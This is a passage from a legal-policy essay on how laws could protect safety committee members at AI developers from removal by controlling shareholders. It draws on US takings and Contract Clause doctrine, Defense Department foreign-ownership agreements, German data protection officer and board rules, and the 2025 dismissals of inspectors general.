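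Even without action by Congress, Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange could try to make a protected safety committee a condition of listing. The rule would not displace Delaware law, so a developer would have to use a method Delaware permits, such as a classified board. The SEC would also have to approve the rule. In December 2024, a federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rule because the rule was not closely enough related to the purposes of the 1934 Act. A safety committee rule would face a similar objection, though an exchange could argue that a catastrophic release would also ruin investors.

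### Would the law take shareholders' property?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the same limit applies to states. The founder could argue that the power to dismiss directors at will is part of her property. *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19c-4*, by the law professor Bainbridge, describes a share as a bundle of rights that includes dividends and votes. Delaware's statute treats shares as personal property, and buyers often pay extra for enough votes to control a company. A controlling stake is worth less if shareholders cannot dismiss the people who block the company's main product.

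She could add that a legislature cannot avoid paying compensation by declaring that the right was never property. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a Minnesota county sold a woman's flat for $40,000 to collect a $15,000 tax debt and kept the rest. State law allowed this, but the Supreme Court held that the woman had a claim to the surplus because the law had long recognised that right.

The state can answer that removal without cause has no comparable history. Bainbridge notes that before the general incorporation laws of the nineteenth century, legislatures set voting rights company by company, and many charters gave each shareholder one vote regardless of how many shares they owned. Delaware had no statutory rule on removal until 1974, and it still lets companies with classified boards require cause. In *Campbell v. Loew's*, Seitz described shareholders' power to remove a director for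 cause as inherent, but a safety committee law would leave that power alone. The state seems to have the better argument, but a court might avoid the question by assuming that the right is property and asking whether the law takes it.

Courts decide whether most regulations are takings using three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station because the building was a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could still run the station profitably.

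The economic effect of a safety committee law would probably be too small to support a takings claim. Courts compare the loss with the value of the whole property, and the founder would keep her dividends, her right to sell and her votes for all the other directors. The Supreme Court has upheld regulations that cut the value of land by about 75%. The largest estimated loss in the research on classified boards was far smaller. A long ban on a flagship model might cost far more, but the founder would have to show how much of that loss came from the rule on removal. If the committee was right about the danger, a court or an agency might have stopped the model anyway.

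Her expectations are a stronger point. She may have accepted years of low pay, or refused to sell shares, to keep control. A shareholder who bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 would have a much weaker claim, because public shareholders there cannot outvote the founders or the trust (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Both also invested under a corporation statute that Delaware amends almost every year, while governments were openly discussing new rules for AI.

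The founder's best argument, which concerns the character of the law, is that it forces her to let people she has rejected control her company's most valuable assets. She could compare it to *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property when it gave union organisers a right to enter their land. The state would reply that *Cedar Point* was about physical entry onto land, and that committee members are directors whom shareholders elected and will eventually be able to replace. They also use their power for safety, much as a building inspector does. Her comparison would be stronger if the government chose the members or if they served for life.

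She would therefore probably lose, but legislators should still take the risk seriously because the government could owe a large sum. The remedy for a taking is normally compensation, so the law could remain in force while the government paid. At the offering price, Anthropic's shares then outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion. If a court found a taking and put the loss at 1%, the government would owe about $11 billion for that company alone. A moderate fixed term and a clear right to remove members for cause would make such a ruling less likely.

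### Can Delaware change the rules for existing companies?

The Constitution's Contract Clause forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". The clause matters if Delaware amends section 141(k), because courts treat a company's charter as a contract and existing shareholders bought their shares under the old rule. It does not apply to Congress, which would need only a rational reason to change existing contracts.

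The founder would first cite *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). New Hampshire had tried to take control of the college by raising the number of trustees from 12 to 21 and adding a board of overseers. The Supreme Court held that the college's charter was a contract the state could not rewrite. Justice Story suggested in a separate opinion that a state could reserve the power to change a charter when granting it, and states soon began to do so.

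Delaware reserves that power in section 394 of its corporation statute. The Supreme Court upheld a similar use of reserved power in *Looker v. Maynard* (1900). Michigan had introduced cumulative voting at existing companies, so majority shareholders could no longer be sure of choosing the whole board. They lost more control than they would under a rule protecting three directors for a few years.

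The founder's strongest reply is *Keller v. Wilson* (1936), in which the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a company use a new amendment to cancel preferred dividends that had already built up. The court held that the state's reserved power did not allow it to destroy vested rights. She could argue that she, too, paid for a right under the old statute and that the state cannot cancel it now.

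The comparison is weak, because the shareholders in *Keller* had already earned a definite sum. The power to remove a director in the future is more like a rule for running the company, and the *Looker* ruling let a state change such a rule. Under the Supreme Court's current test, the founder would also have to show that the law substantially impairs her contract. If she did, Delaware could still defend the law as a reasonable way to pursue an important public purpose, and preventing a catastrophic release would surely count as one.

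A shareholder would have a stronger case if her right to dismiss a director came from a separate contract. Suppose an investor put $5 billion into an unlisted developer in return for a written right to appoint one director and dismiss that director at any time. The developer then puts the director on its safety committee, and a new state law cancels the right to dismiss. Delaware could argue that the contract was always subject to its corporation statute, but section 394 refers to charters, and the investor bargained specifically for the right the law removed. The simplest solution would be to bar directors appointed under such contracts from the committee, which would let the investor keep both its director and its right to dismiss him.

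California would have a weaker legal position than Delaware if it voided shareholders' votes at Delaware companies, because it has no reserved power over charters granted by another state. It would have to justify the law by its public purpose. California would avoid most of this difficulty if it instead placed a condition on releasing models in the state, because that would leave the charter unchanged.

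## Government-approved directors at foreign-owned defence contractors

The Defense Department already limits some foreign owners' power to remove directors of American defence contractors. The owners agree to these limits because their companies could not otherwise do classified work. Under the strictest terms, an owner can remove a protected director only for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or, with the government's permission, a breach of the agreement. An AI developer that doesn't need classified work would have much less reason to accept such terms.

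The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) applies to every company with access to federal classified information. Such a company needs a facility security clearance. Under the definition in the Code's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, foreign ownership threatens the clearance if the owner could use its power over management to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work. The company must then agree to measures in section 117.11 of the manual that reduce this risk. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, negotiates and supervises most of these agreements.

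### The four main agreements

The choice of agreement depends on how much control the foreign owner has. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a Danish corporation that owns 25% of a contractor and can appoint someone to its board. A security control agreement would suit this arrangement. Under the agreement, the contractor must have at least one outside director, a US citizen with a security clearance and normally no earlier connection with the contractor or its foreign owner. The owner's representatives, called inside directors, take part in business decisions but cannot see classified information.

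A special security agreement is for a contractor that a foreign owner effectively controls. The contractor's board typically has three outside directors, one or two executives with clearances, and one or two inside directors. The owner keeps its votes, but the contractor may need a special government finding before it can get access to top secret and other highly sensitive material. Every company in the chain of ownership may have to sign. Law Insider's *Special Security Agreement* (2007) bound a Luxembourg parent, a Hungarian company, two Delaware companies, and the Maryland contractor they owned.

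Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps its shares but gives its voting rights to three US citizens approved by DCSA. These proxy holders become directors, and they can appoint and remove all the other directors. They run the company as if they owned it, though they need the owner's consent to sell the business, merge it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. The owner still receives dividends. A voting trust is almost identical, but the owner also transfers legal title to its shares to the three citizens, who are called trustees. Because the owner gives up so much control under either agreement, the contractor can see any classified information its work requires.

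All four agreements require a permanent government security committee, according to ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work*. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any directors who are company executives with security clearances. Inside directors cannot belong to it. The committee makes sure the company protects classified information and export-controlled technology.

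DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, the government's model text, also protects the people the government security committee relies on. The company cannot remove its facility security officer, who advises the committee, without the consent of the committee's chair. The owner's other companies cannot recruit the contractor's staff without the committee's approval, and the owner's representatives need a proxy holder's permission to visit. A safety committee could use similar rules to protect the researchers who test models. But like an audit committee, the government security committee has no general power to stop the company from selling a product.

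### Who can remove a protected director

Law Insider's *Security Control Agreement* (2016) covers the contractor SSL MDA Holdings, a Delaware company wholly owned by a listed Canadian corporation. The owner could remove any director for any reason that state law and the company's own rules allowed. But the removal of an outside director took effect only after DCSA's predecessor had stated in writing that it did not object and had approved a successor. The company also had to notify the agency at least 20 days before the proposed removal date. Special security agreements usually contain the same clause.

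Under these terms, the founder with 60% of the votes could not dismiss her three committee members within the week. She would have to give notice, find acceptable replacements and wait for the agency's answer, and the clause sets no deadline for that answer. But she would need a good reason only if the agency insisted on one.

The clause also had an exception that let the owner remove an outside director at once to prevent a legal violation or "actual or possible damage to the Company", as long as it told the agency no later than the moment of removal. She could exploit this exception, since the clause did not specify who decided whether the danger was real. She would argue that losing the market to a competitor was possible damage, and the model might be out by the time the agency replied. A safety committee law should limit emergency removal to conduct such as leaking secrets and state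 that a delayed release is not an emergency.

Proxy holders are protected from removal without cause. The owner can remove one for gross negligence or wilful misconduct without DCSA's consent, but must give the agency 20 days' notice first. The removal takes effect only once a qualified successor has been identified, and DCSA must approve the successor's appointment. The owner can also petition to remove a proxy holder for breaking the agreement, which includes failing to protect the owner's "legitimate economic interests". DCSA alone decides whether to grant that petition.

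| Agreement | Owner's grounds for removal | DCSA's role |
|---|---|---|
| Security control agreement | Any reason state law and the company's rules allow | Must state no objection and approve a successor, except in an emergency |
| Special security agreement | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| Proxy agreement | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Receives 20 days' notice and must approve a successor |
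| Proxy agreement | Breach of the agreement | Must consent |
| Voting trust | Substantially the same as for a proxy agreement | Substantially the same |

The proxy agreement also stops an owner from replacing a careful director with a friend. The remaining proxy holders nominate the successor, and the owner may not even suggest a name. The owner can veto nominees without giving a reason, but if it vetoes three in a row, the third takes the seat once DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals for reasonable cause. The owner also cannot pressure a proxy holder by cutting his pay, because the terms of his pay cannot change while he serves.

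The Defense Security Service, which later became DCSA, said in *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) that it would withdraw its approval of a protected director who was no longer doing the job effectively. It would first give the director, the company and the owner notice and a chance to respond. Most protected directors serve for five years, or for as long as the agreement lasts, and then need a new nomination. A director who wants another term therefore has to satisfy both the owner and the agency.

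The model proxy agreement gives a wrongly removed proxy holder no right to a hearing or reinstatement. The Defense Department has the final say on what the agreement means, and only the government can impose the penalties it lists for a serious breach. The government can cancel the company's classified contracts or move them to a competitor at the company's expense, revoke its clearance, and bar it from all federal contracts. Disputes over these clauses rarely become public, so it is hard to know how often an owner has tried to remove a proxy holder.

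### Why Delaware law is not an obstacle

In *VAALCO*, the court struck down a charter clause that took a power away from shareholders. By contrast, a foreign owner that signs a proxy agreement gives its own votes to someone else, which Delaware law allows. Section 218 of the state's corporation statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets shareholders transfer their shares to a voting trustee for any period they agree on. The proxy holders or trustees can still use section 141(k) to remove other directors without cause.

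An owner may find it easier to get out of a proxy agreement than a voting trust. Section 212(e) allows an irrevocable proxy only if it is "coupled with an interest sufficient in law" (Delaware Business Court Insider, 2022). An owner could argue that the proxy holders have no such interest, because the government chose them for having no stake in the company.

A later buyer of the shares might also claim not to be bound. In *Hawkins v. Daniel*, three people held an irrevocable proxy over 75% of a company's shares. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that such a proxy could bind a new owner only if its language was particularly clear, and found that this proxy's language was not clear enough. To prevent this problem, DCSA's model agreement requires a notice on the share certificates.

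An owner that won such an argument would probably regret it, because the company could lose its clearance, and a contractor that depends on classified work might then lose most of its business. The agreements coexist with Delaware law mainly because the owner has agreed to them and has a strong financial reason to honour them. It also helps that a single owner often holds all the shares, so no other shareholder can object.

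### Security directors in foreign-investment reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It can approve a purchase on conditions, such as the appointment of a government-approved security director. DCSA treats these conditions as separate from its own agreements, so a contractor might be subject to both.

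The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can act on foreign investment in a company even if the company does not want classified work. It can fine a company that breaks its promises to the committee, and in 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile. It could require an AI developer to have a security director if the developer sold a large stake to a foreign investor, but it would have no such power over a developer with only American owners.

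The U.S. government gained the right to appoint one independent director of U.S. Steel, a Delaware company, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought it in June 2025. To get the purchase approved, the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a "golden share", a special share that carries this right. If the charter gives the right to a separate class of share, Nippon Steel should not be able to remove the director without cause. The government must also consent to some business decisions, including moving production abroad. Trump or his designee exercises these powers while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments will do so afterwards.

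The administration soon used the golden share for a purpose that had little to do with protecting secrets. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after officials threatened to block the plan, The Wall Street Journal reported. Protecting jobs may have been a good reason to intervene, and a domestic steel supply has some military value. But an AI developer would have to expect that a government with similar powers might use them for purposes other than safety.

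### Evidence on how well the agreements work

There is little evidence on whether protected directors stand up to foreign owners in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2005 that the Defense Department could not ensure that its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient. The department did not track how long these contractors held classified information before any protection was in place, and some contractors had not reported foreign business deals when they happened. In 2018 the auditors reported that the department's agency responsible for security reviews had been unable to review security at about 60% of all cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016.

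Both audits examined the government's supervision, not the directors' independence. A director who is hard to remove may still miss a breach, and so may the government. An AI law that relied on a government agency to protect committee members would need to give that agency enough staff to know what was happening inside the developers.

The Defense Security Service spent more than a year consulting officials and companies before its 2018 paper, and concluded that the directors' role could be much stronger. It planned to require regular evaluations and training, and expected to reject most nominees who already sat on more than three other boards. It warned that a board of only security experts might ruin the business and that a board of only executives might put secrets at risk. The agency acknowledged that these directors serve "multiple masters". The proxy agreement ranks their duties, putting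 the American national interest ahead of those of the company and its owner. A safety committee's members would need an equally clear ranking of their duties.

### Would an AI developer sign?

A government contract is the easiest place to try similar terms. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If Congress authorized it, the department could refuse to buy from a developer whose safety committee lacked protected members. At the founder's company, her signature might be enough, because the other shareholders have only 40% of the votes and could not remove a director without her. She would have to give up her power both to remove the members early and to replace them at annual meetings. At OpenAI the nonprofit would have to sign. At Anthropic the trust would have to sign, along with the founders if any member depended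 on the ordinary vote. A company with many small shareholders would need another arrangement, such as a classified board.

But the founder could refuse to sign the agreement, or sign it and leave later. DCSA can end a proxy agreement once the company no longer needs its clearance. If the committee blocked a model worth billions of dollars, she might give up a $200 million contract to get rid of the committee. The threat of losing government contracts works on defence contractors because many have few other customers. For an AI developer, the agreement would have to protect the current members until their terms ended, even if the company stopped working for the government.

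Congress could remove the choice by requiring a licence to release any frontier model. The founder would then have to give up her power over the committee to keep her main business, so she would have a better argument that she had not really consented. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the federal government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell the rest as a special benefit they had accepted in exchange.

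The government could cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Court let it require pesticide makers to disclose safety data as a condition of selling their products. In *Horne* the Court distinguished that case because pesticides are hazardous and raisins are not. A model that can help someone build a weapon seems closer to a pesticide, and a rule on removing directors takes no physical property. A court might well uphold a licence condition, but it would judge the condition as regulation, not as a bargain the founder had freely made.

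If an agency had to consent to removals, the administration could use that power to influence the committee, because the agency's officials would normally answer to the president. DCSA's officials usually want different things from a foreign owner, since they are protecting American secrets. But an administration racing China might want a powerful model released as quickly as the founder does, and could then approve the removal of every member who objected. It could also protect a member who did what it wanted, or delay a successor it disliked.

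A safety law could reduce this danger by letting the agency object to a removal but not start one or give final approval. The founder would have to notify the agency and state her reasons, and a court would then decide whether she had cause. If a member left, the remaining members could nominate the successor under the proxy agreement's three-veto rule, and the court, not the agency, would hear any appeal from the founder.

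## Germany's protected data protection officers and company directors

German law protects some people inside private companies from dismissal, whether or not the owners agree. The clearest example is the data protection officer, an employee or contractor who checks that a company handles personal data lawfully. A company needs a serious reason to remove its officer, and German courts have held that reorganising the department is not one. But the officer can only monitor and advise, while German directors have far more power but are easier for a determined majority of shareholders to remove.

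### The European rule and the German one

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large amounts of sensitive data. Under Article 38(3), the company may not tell the officer how to do the job, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing his tasks". The officer reports directly to top management.

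Germany requires a data protection officer at many more companies. The threshold was ten people regularly working on automated data processing until November 2019, when it rose to 20. A company that is legally required to have an officer needs serious cause to remove that person from the post or end their employment. The protection against losing employment continues for a year after the post ends.

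Section 626 of Germany's Civil Code requires serious cause to dismiss any employee without notice. The employer must show that, given the facts and both sides' interests, it cannot reasonably be expected to keep the person even until a normal notice period ends. It must also dismiss the person within two weeks of learning those facts.

The GDPR prohibits companies from dismissing data protection officers for doing their job, while German law requires a good reason for any dismissal. Suppose the founder dismissed her head of safety for opposing a release and called it a restructuring. Under a rule like the GDPR's, a court would have to decide whether the restructuring was the real reason. Under a rule like Germany's, it could accept that the restructuring was genuine and still rule against the founder because that reason wasn't good enough.

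### Leistritz: a reorganisation is not serious cause

Leistritz, an engineering company in Nuremberg, hired a lawyer in January 2018 to lead its legal team and made her its data protection officer from 1 February. The judgments call her LH. On 13 July, days before she completed six months of employment, the company gave her notice of dismissal.

Leistritz argued that it was free to organise its own business. According to the regional appeal court's judgment, *Feststellung der Unwirksamkeit einer Kündigung eines Datenschutzbeauftragten* (LArbG Nürnberg, 2020), the company had decided to abolish LH's position, send most legal work to an outside firm and hire an external data protection officer. The company said mistakes in data protection had become so risky that it needed a specialist. German courts do not normally ask whether such a business decision is wise. Leistritz also argued that the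 GDPR forbade only dismissals for performing the officer's tasks, and that Germany could not add a stricter rule.

The trial court replied that a company may choose its officer freely but cannot undo the choice just by reorganising. Otherwise the protection would last only as long as the company wanted. The appeal court agreed that organisational, financial or staffing reasons for switching to an outside officer are not serious cause.

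Germany's highest labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, thought LH would win under German law but was unsure whether EU law allowed the German rule, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2020). Most German commentators regarded the rule as ordinary employment law, which member states may write for themselves. A minority objected that the rule put companies under economic pressure to keep an officer permanently once appointed.

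In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU held that the GDPR protects data protection officers' independence but does not regulate their whole employment relationship, so a member state may require just cause even for a dismissal unrelated to the officer's work. The court added, however, that national protection must not force a company to keep an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or who fails to do the job as the GDPR requires.

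In August 2022 the Bundesarbeitsgericht ruled for LH. It accepted that the rule restricted the employer's constitutional freedom to do business, but found the restriction proportionate, according to the headnotes published by Pelke (2022). It also held that a company that has given only ordinary notice cannot justify the dismissal by showing that it had serious cause at the time. A similar rule would stop the founder from dismissing a committee member first and looking for misconduct afterwards. The law firm Bird & Bird thought the ruling had not fully resolved the conflict between German employment protection and the GDPR.

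LH won her case, but her remedy was limited. The trial court declared that she was still the data protection officer and ordered Leistritz to keep employing her as head of the legal team while the case continued. However, it found no legal basis for ordering the company to let her work as data protection officer in the meantime. Leistritz said an outside firm had taken over that work two days after the company gave her notice. The final ruling came four years later.

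A safety committee member with the same remedy could keep her salary and title while somebody else approved the models. If she had a right to keep voting until a court ruled, she would therefore also need access to meetings and test results, and approvals given without her should not count.

### X-FAB: when an officer has a conflict of interest

X-FAB Dresden, part of a group that makes computer chips, appointed an employee known as FC as its data protection officer in June 2015. Its parent company and the group's other German subsidiaries also appointed him, so that they would all follow the same standard. FC also chaired the works council, which represents employees in dealings with management.

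In September 2017 the data protection regulator in the state of Thuringia told the parent company that FC's two roles might conflict. The company defended him, citing an earlier ruling by the Bundesarbeitsgericht. The regulator was not persuaded, and in November it announced that FC was unfit for the post, that it would appoint an officer itself if the company did not, and that the company could face a fine of up to €50,000. A week later the companies removed FC from the post, though he kept his job.

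FC won in two German courts before the Bundesarbeitsgericht referred his case to the CJEU. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU again accepted the German rule but added that it must not protect an officer whose conflict of interest prevents him from working independently. An officer may have other duties in the company, as long as they don't include deciding why and how it processes personal data, because he would be reviewing his own decisions. The CJEU left national courts to decide whether a particular officer has such a conflict.

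The Bundesarbeitsgericht upheld FC's removal as data protection officer in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023). A works council decides what employee data to request and how to use it, and its chair represents it in dealings with others. The court thought this gave FC, as chair, too much influence over data he was supposed to monitor, but it did not decide whether ordinary works council members would have the same conflict. An overlap between two roles is serious cause for removal only if it calls the officer's independence into question. The court said serious cause could also include betraying secrets, persistently neglecting the duty to monitor, or lacking the necessary expertise.

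A safety committee law needs a similar exception. If a member took a job running the team that trains the models, she would be judging her own work, and the company should be able to replace her. But the founder could create a conflict on purpose by giving a troublesome member a product to launch and then declaring her unfit to review it. X-FAB's parent had defended FC's two roles two months before the group relied on them to remove him. The law should let a member give up the conflicting role before the company can remove her from the committee.

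Committee members could also lose protection if their company falls below the threshold for it. Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2019) concerned the older German statute, under which an officer's full protection ended when the company no longer had enough staff for an officer to be compulsory, leaving only the temporary protection that follows the end of the post. An AI developer might get below a spending threshold by moving its training work to another company in the group. A safety law could prevent this by counting the whole group's spending and protecting current members until their terms end.

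### Who can remove a German director

A large German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders elect some or all of the supervisory board. Employees elect a third of it at companies with more than 500 employees and half at companies with more than 2,000. The rules on removal come mainly from sections 84 and 103 of the Stock Corporation Act and from the Co-determination Act of 1976, which covers companies with more than 2,000 employees.

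| Post | Who can end it early | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Management board member | The supervisory board | Serious cause |
| Supervisory board member elected by shareholders | The shareholders | Three-quarters of the votes cast, unless the company's articles set another requirement |
| Supervisory board member appointed by one shareholder under the articles | That shareholder | No reason |
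| Employee representative at a company with more than 2,000 employees | The employees or their delegates | A formal request, then three-quarters of the votes cast |

For most employee representatives, three-quarters of the eligible employees must request removal. If a trade union nominated the representative, the union must make the request. A court can also remove any supervisory board member for serious cause if the board asks it to.

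Members of the management board have terms of up to five years, and the supervisory board cannot give them orders. But the supervisory board can remove them for serious cause, which section 84 defines to include a vote of no confidence by the shareholders, unless they voted for plainly arbitrary reasons. With 60% of the votes, the founder could win such a vote after the managers refused to release a model, and a court would probably not call a disagreement over business strategy arbitrary. The supervisory board could still refuse to remove the managers. If it did remove them, they would be out of office until a court gave a final ruling that the removal was invalid, which could take years.

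This makes sense for managers, who run a business on behalf of its owners, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety committee. A for-cause rule for committee members should therefore exclude loss of shareholders' confidence as a cause.

The founder would find it harder to remove a member of the supervisory board. If every shareholder voted, her 60% would fall short of the required three-quarters. But the law counts only votes cast, so if holders of a fifth of the shares stayed away, her 60 votes out of 80 would be exactly enough. The company's articles could also lower the requirement to a simple majority. A safety law that used a supermajority should count all the shares and not let the company lower the threshold.

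She could not vote out the employee representatives at all. As with Anthropic's trust, the power of removal belongs to someone other than the shareholders, in this case the employees, who can use it for any reason. Employees would not necessarily guard safety better, especially at a developer where many of them own shares, but a founder would find it hard to persuade three-quarters of them to act within a week.

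### What the 1979 judgment said about shareholders' property

Companies, employers' associations and a shareholders' association challenged the Co-determination Act in the Federal Constitutional Court. They argued, among other things, that giving employees half the seats on the supervisory board took shareholders' property. The court upheld the Act on 1 March 1979.

The court accepted that Article 14 of Germany's constitution protects shares as property, including shareholders' influence over the company as well as the shares' financial value. But it held that the Act limited that property rather than taking it. A legislature has more freedom to limit property when the owner's use of it affects other people who depend on it. Shares in a large company affect thousands of employees, and the shares matter less to an owner's personal freedom than a home does.

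This reasoning would help to defend a safety committee law. A frontier model could affect millions of people who have no connection with its developer, and they arguably need more protection than employees, who have a contract and can resign. The court also let the legislature act on a reasonable forecast of the Act's effects, but required it to correct the law if the forecast proved wrong. A legislature protecting safety committees would also have to rely on a forecast.

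But the court relied heavily on shareholders keeping the final say. If the two halves of a supervisory board deadlock, the chair has a second vote, and the shareholders' representatives can choose the chair if the two sides cannot agree. The court did not decide whether full equality between employees and shareholders would be constitutional. Three protected directors on a board of nine would leave shareholders with a larger share of the seats than the Act does. If those three could veto a release, however, shareholders would lose the final say over the company's most important product until the directors' terms ended. A German court might still uphold the law because of the danger, but its 1979 reasoning would not be enough.

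### An auditor's disagreement is not grounds for dismissal

The EU's Audit Directive comes closest to the clause a safety committee would need. Article 38 allows companies to dismiss their outside auditors only on "proper grounds", which do not include a difference of opinion over accounting treatments or audit procedures. If an auditor leaves early, both the company and the auditor must explain why to the authority that supervises auditors.

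Germany goes further by letting only a court replace an auditor once the company has engaged one. The company's boards or shareholders with a large enough stake can apply to the court. But a German company normally appoints its auditor for one year at a time, so it can get rid of a difficult auditor by choosing another the next year.

A legislature could adapt the clause to read, "A difference of opinion about whether a model is safe enough to train or release, or about what testing it needs, is not cause for removal." Without the words about testing, the founder could accept that a member was entitled to vote no, but remove him for insisting on another month of tests.

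The clause would be harder to apply than the auditors' version. Accounting has detailed written standards, so a court can ask whether an auditor's view was a possible reading of them. But experts often disagree about how to measure a model's dangers, and the tests change with each generation of models. The founder could therefore present a disagreement as incompetence by arguing that no competent person would have failed the model.

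The law has to allow that argument in some cases, since it would be unreasonable to keep a member who cannot understand a test report. It could require evidence of incompetence beyond the disputed decision itself, such as unread reports, missed meetings or repeated basic errors. This would occasionally protect a member who prepared carefully and still had terrible judgement. That seems acceptable if his term is short and he needs other members' votes to stop a release, but it would be harder to accept if he could stop one alone.

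The company should also have to prove its grounds for removing a member. Otherwise the member would have to show what the founder was thinking, even though the company holds most of the evidence. The EU Whistleblower Directive already shifts the burden of proof to employers in some retaliation cases.

### What Delaware could not copy

An American legislature could copy the rule on data protection officers most easily for a chief safety officer or another employee. The rule would be a bigger change in the United States than it was in Germany, where most employers with more than ten staff need a justified reason to dismiss anyone who has worked for them for over six months. A developer used to at-will employment might fight harder to keep its freedom to dismiss a safety officer.

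The rules on directors are harder to copy. German shareholders can remove managers only by persuading the supervisory board to act, while a Delaware company has a single board that answers directly to shareholders. A Delaware developer could set up an internal panel and call it a supervisory board, but the company's directors would still be subject to section 141(k). Under *VAALCO*, a company cannot limit removal to serious cause for directors whom shareholders elect every year.

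Germany also avoids the competition between states that makes an American law difficult, because one national statute governs its stock corporations and their articles may depart from it only where it expressly allows. In the United States, only Congress could create such a uniform rule. An American court would not have to follow the German judgment on property or the CJEU's rulings, but a lawyer could cite them to show that for-cause protection is workable.

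### Do protected officers act more independently?

There is little evidence that stronger protection makes officers more independent. The best test would be to compare German officers with officers in EU countries that rely on the GDPR's rule alone, but no published study appears to have done this. Differences in regulators, company size and employment law would make the comparison difficult.

In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, reported on a survey with more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they did not receive instructions on how to do their work, but regulators found that some had too few resources, conflicting roles or no direct access to top management. The answers were self-reported, and officers who fear their employer might not admit it. The survey did not test whether officers with better protection from dismissal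 were more willing to object.

*Leistritz* and *X-FAB* don't settle the question either. As far as the judgments show, neither dispute began because the company disliked the officer's advice. LH's case shows that a for-cause rule can block a dismissal made as part of a reorganisation, but not that the rule would have made her advice more cautious.

There is better evidence on how directors whom shareholders cannot remove affect a company. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) studied a 1994 reform that ended the requirement for employee representatives at newly formed German stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep them. Companies that still had the representatives invested no less than the newer ones and had more capital per worker. This suggests that having a minority of directors chosen by someone other than shareholders need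 not deter investors. But shareholders' representatives held two-thirds of the seats at those companies and could outvote the employee representatives on every decision, including whether to launch a product.

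## The firing of federal inspectors general in 2025

A legislature could let shareholders dismiss a safety committee member for any reason, as long as they first gave 30 days' notice and published the reason. Federal inspectors general, who look for fraud and waste inside government agencies, have similar protection from dismissal by the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice or detailed reasons. A judge found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, largely because he could lawfully have removed them again a month later.

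### How the law protects inspectors general

Congress created the inspector general posts in the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes inspectors general as independent, nonpartisan officials who lead offices that review agencies' work. The inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services led more than 1,600 auditors, investigators, lawyers and other staff, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS inspector general*. Inspectors general can investigate and report, but they cannot stop an agency's programme.

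At the main agencies, the president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. The Act, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Appointments*, requires the president to choose on integrity and professional ability, regardless of party. The agency's head supervises the inspector general but normally cannot block an investigation. The Act's purpose clause, reproduced by the housing department's inspector general's office (HUD OIG), requires inspectors general to keep both the agency's head and Congress "fully and currently informed".

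The president can remove an inspector general without showing misconduct or neglect, but must send both houses of Congress a written rationale with "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places this rule between removal without limits and removal only for cause. Nobody has to approve the reasons, so even a bad reason is enough if it is specific. The inspector general's only protections are the delay and the president's duty to explain the removal to Congress, which may object.

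Congress added the 30-day wait in 2008 and the requirement for detailed reasons in 2022. Between those changes, presidents could give reasons that explained little. Barack Obama told Congress in 2009 that he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in Gerald Walpin, who oversaw a national volunteering agency, and Trump used almost the same words in 2020 about the intelligence agencies' inspector general (Congressional Research Service, 2020). A bipartisan group of senators objected that lost confidence was not a sufficient explanation. In 2020 the House also passed a bill that would have allowed removal only on listed grounds such as malfeasance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. Congress did not enact that limit and instead required presidents to give more detailed reasons.

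The statute also bars the president from putting an inspector general on leave during the 30 days unless he specifically finds a threat to employees or to the government's interests. When a post becomes vacant, the inspector general's first assistant takes over, unless the president chooses another official who already works in an inspector general's office.

### Two-sentence emails

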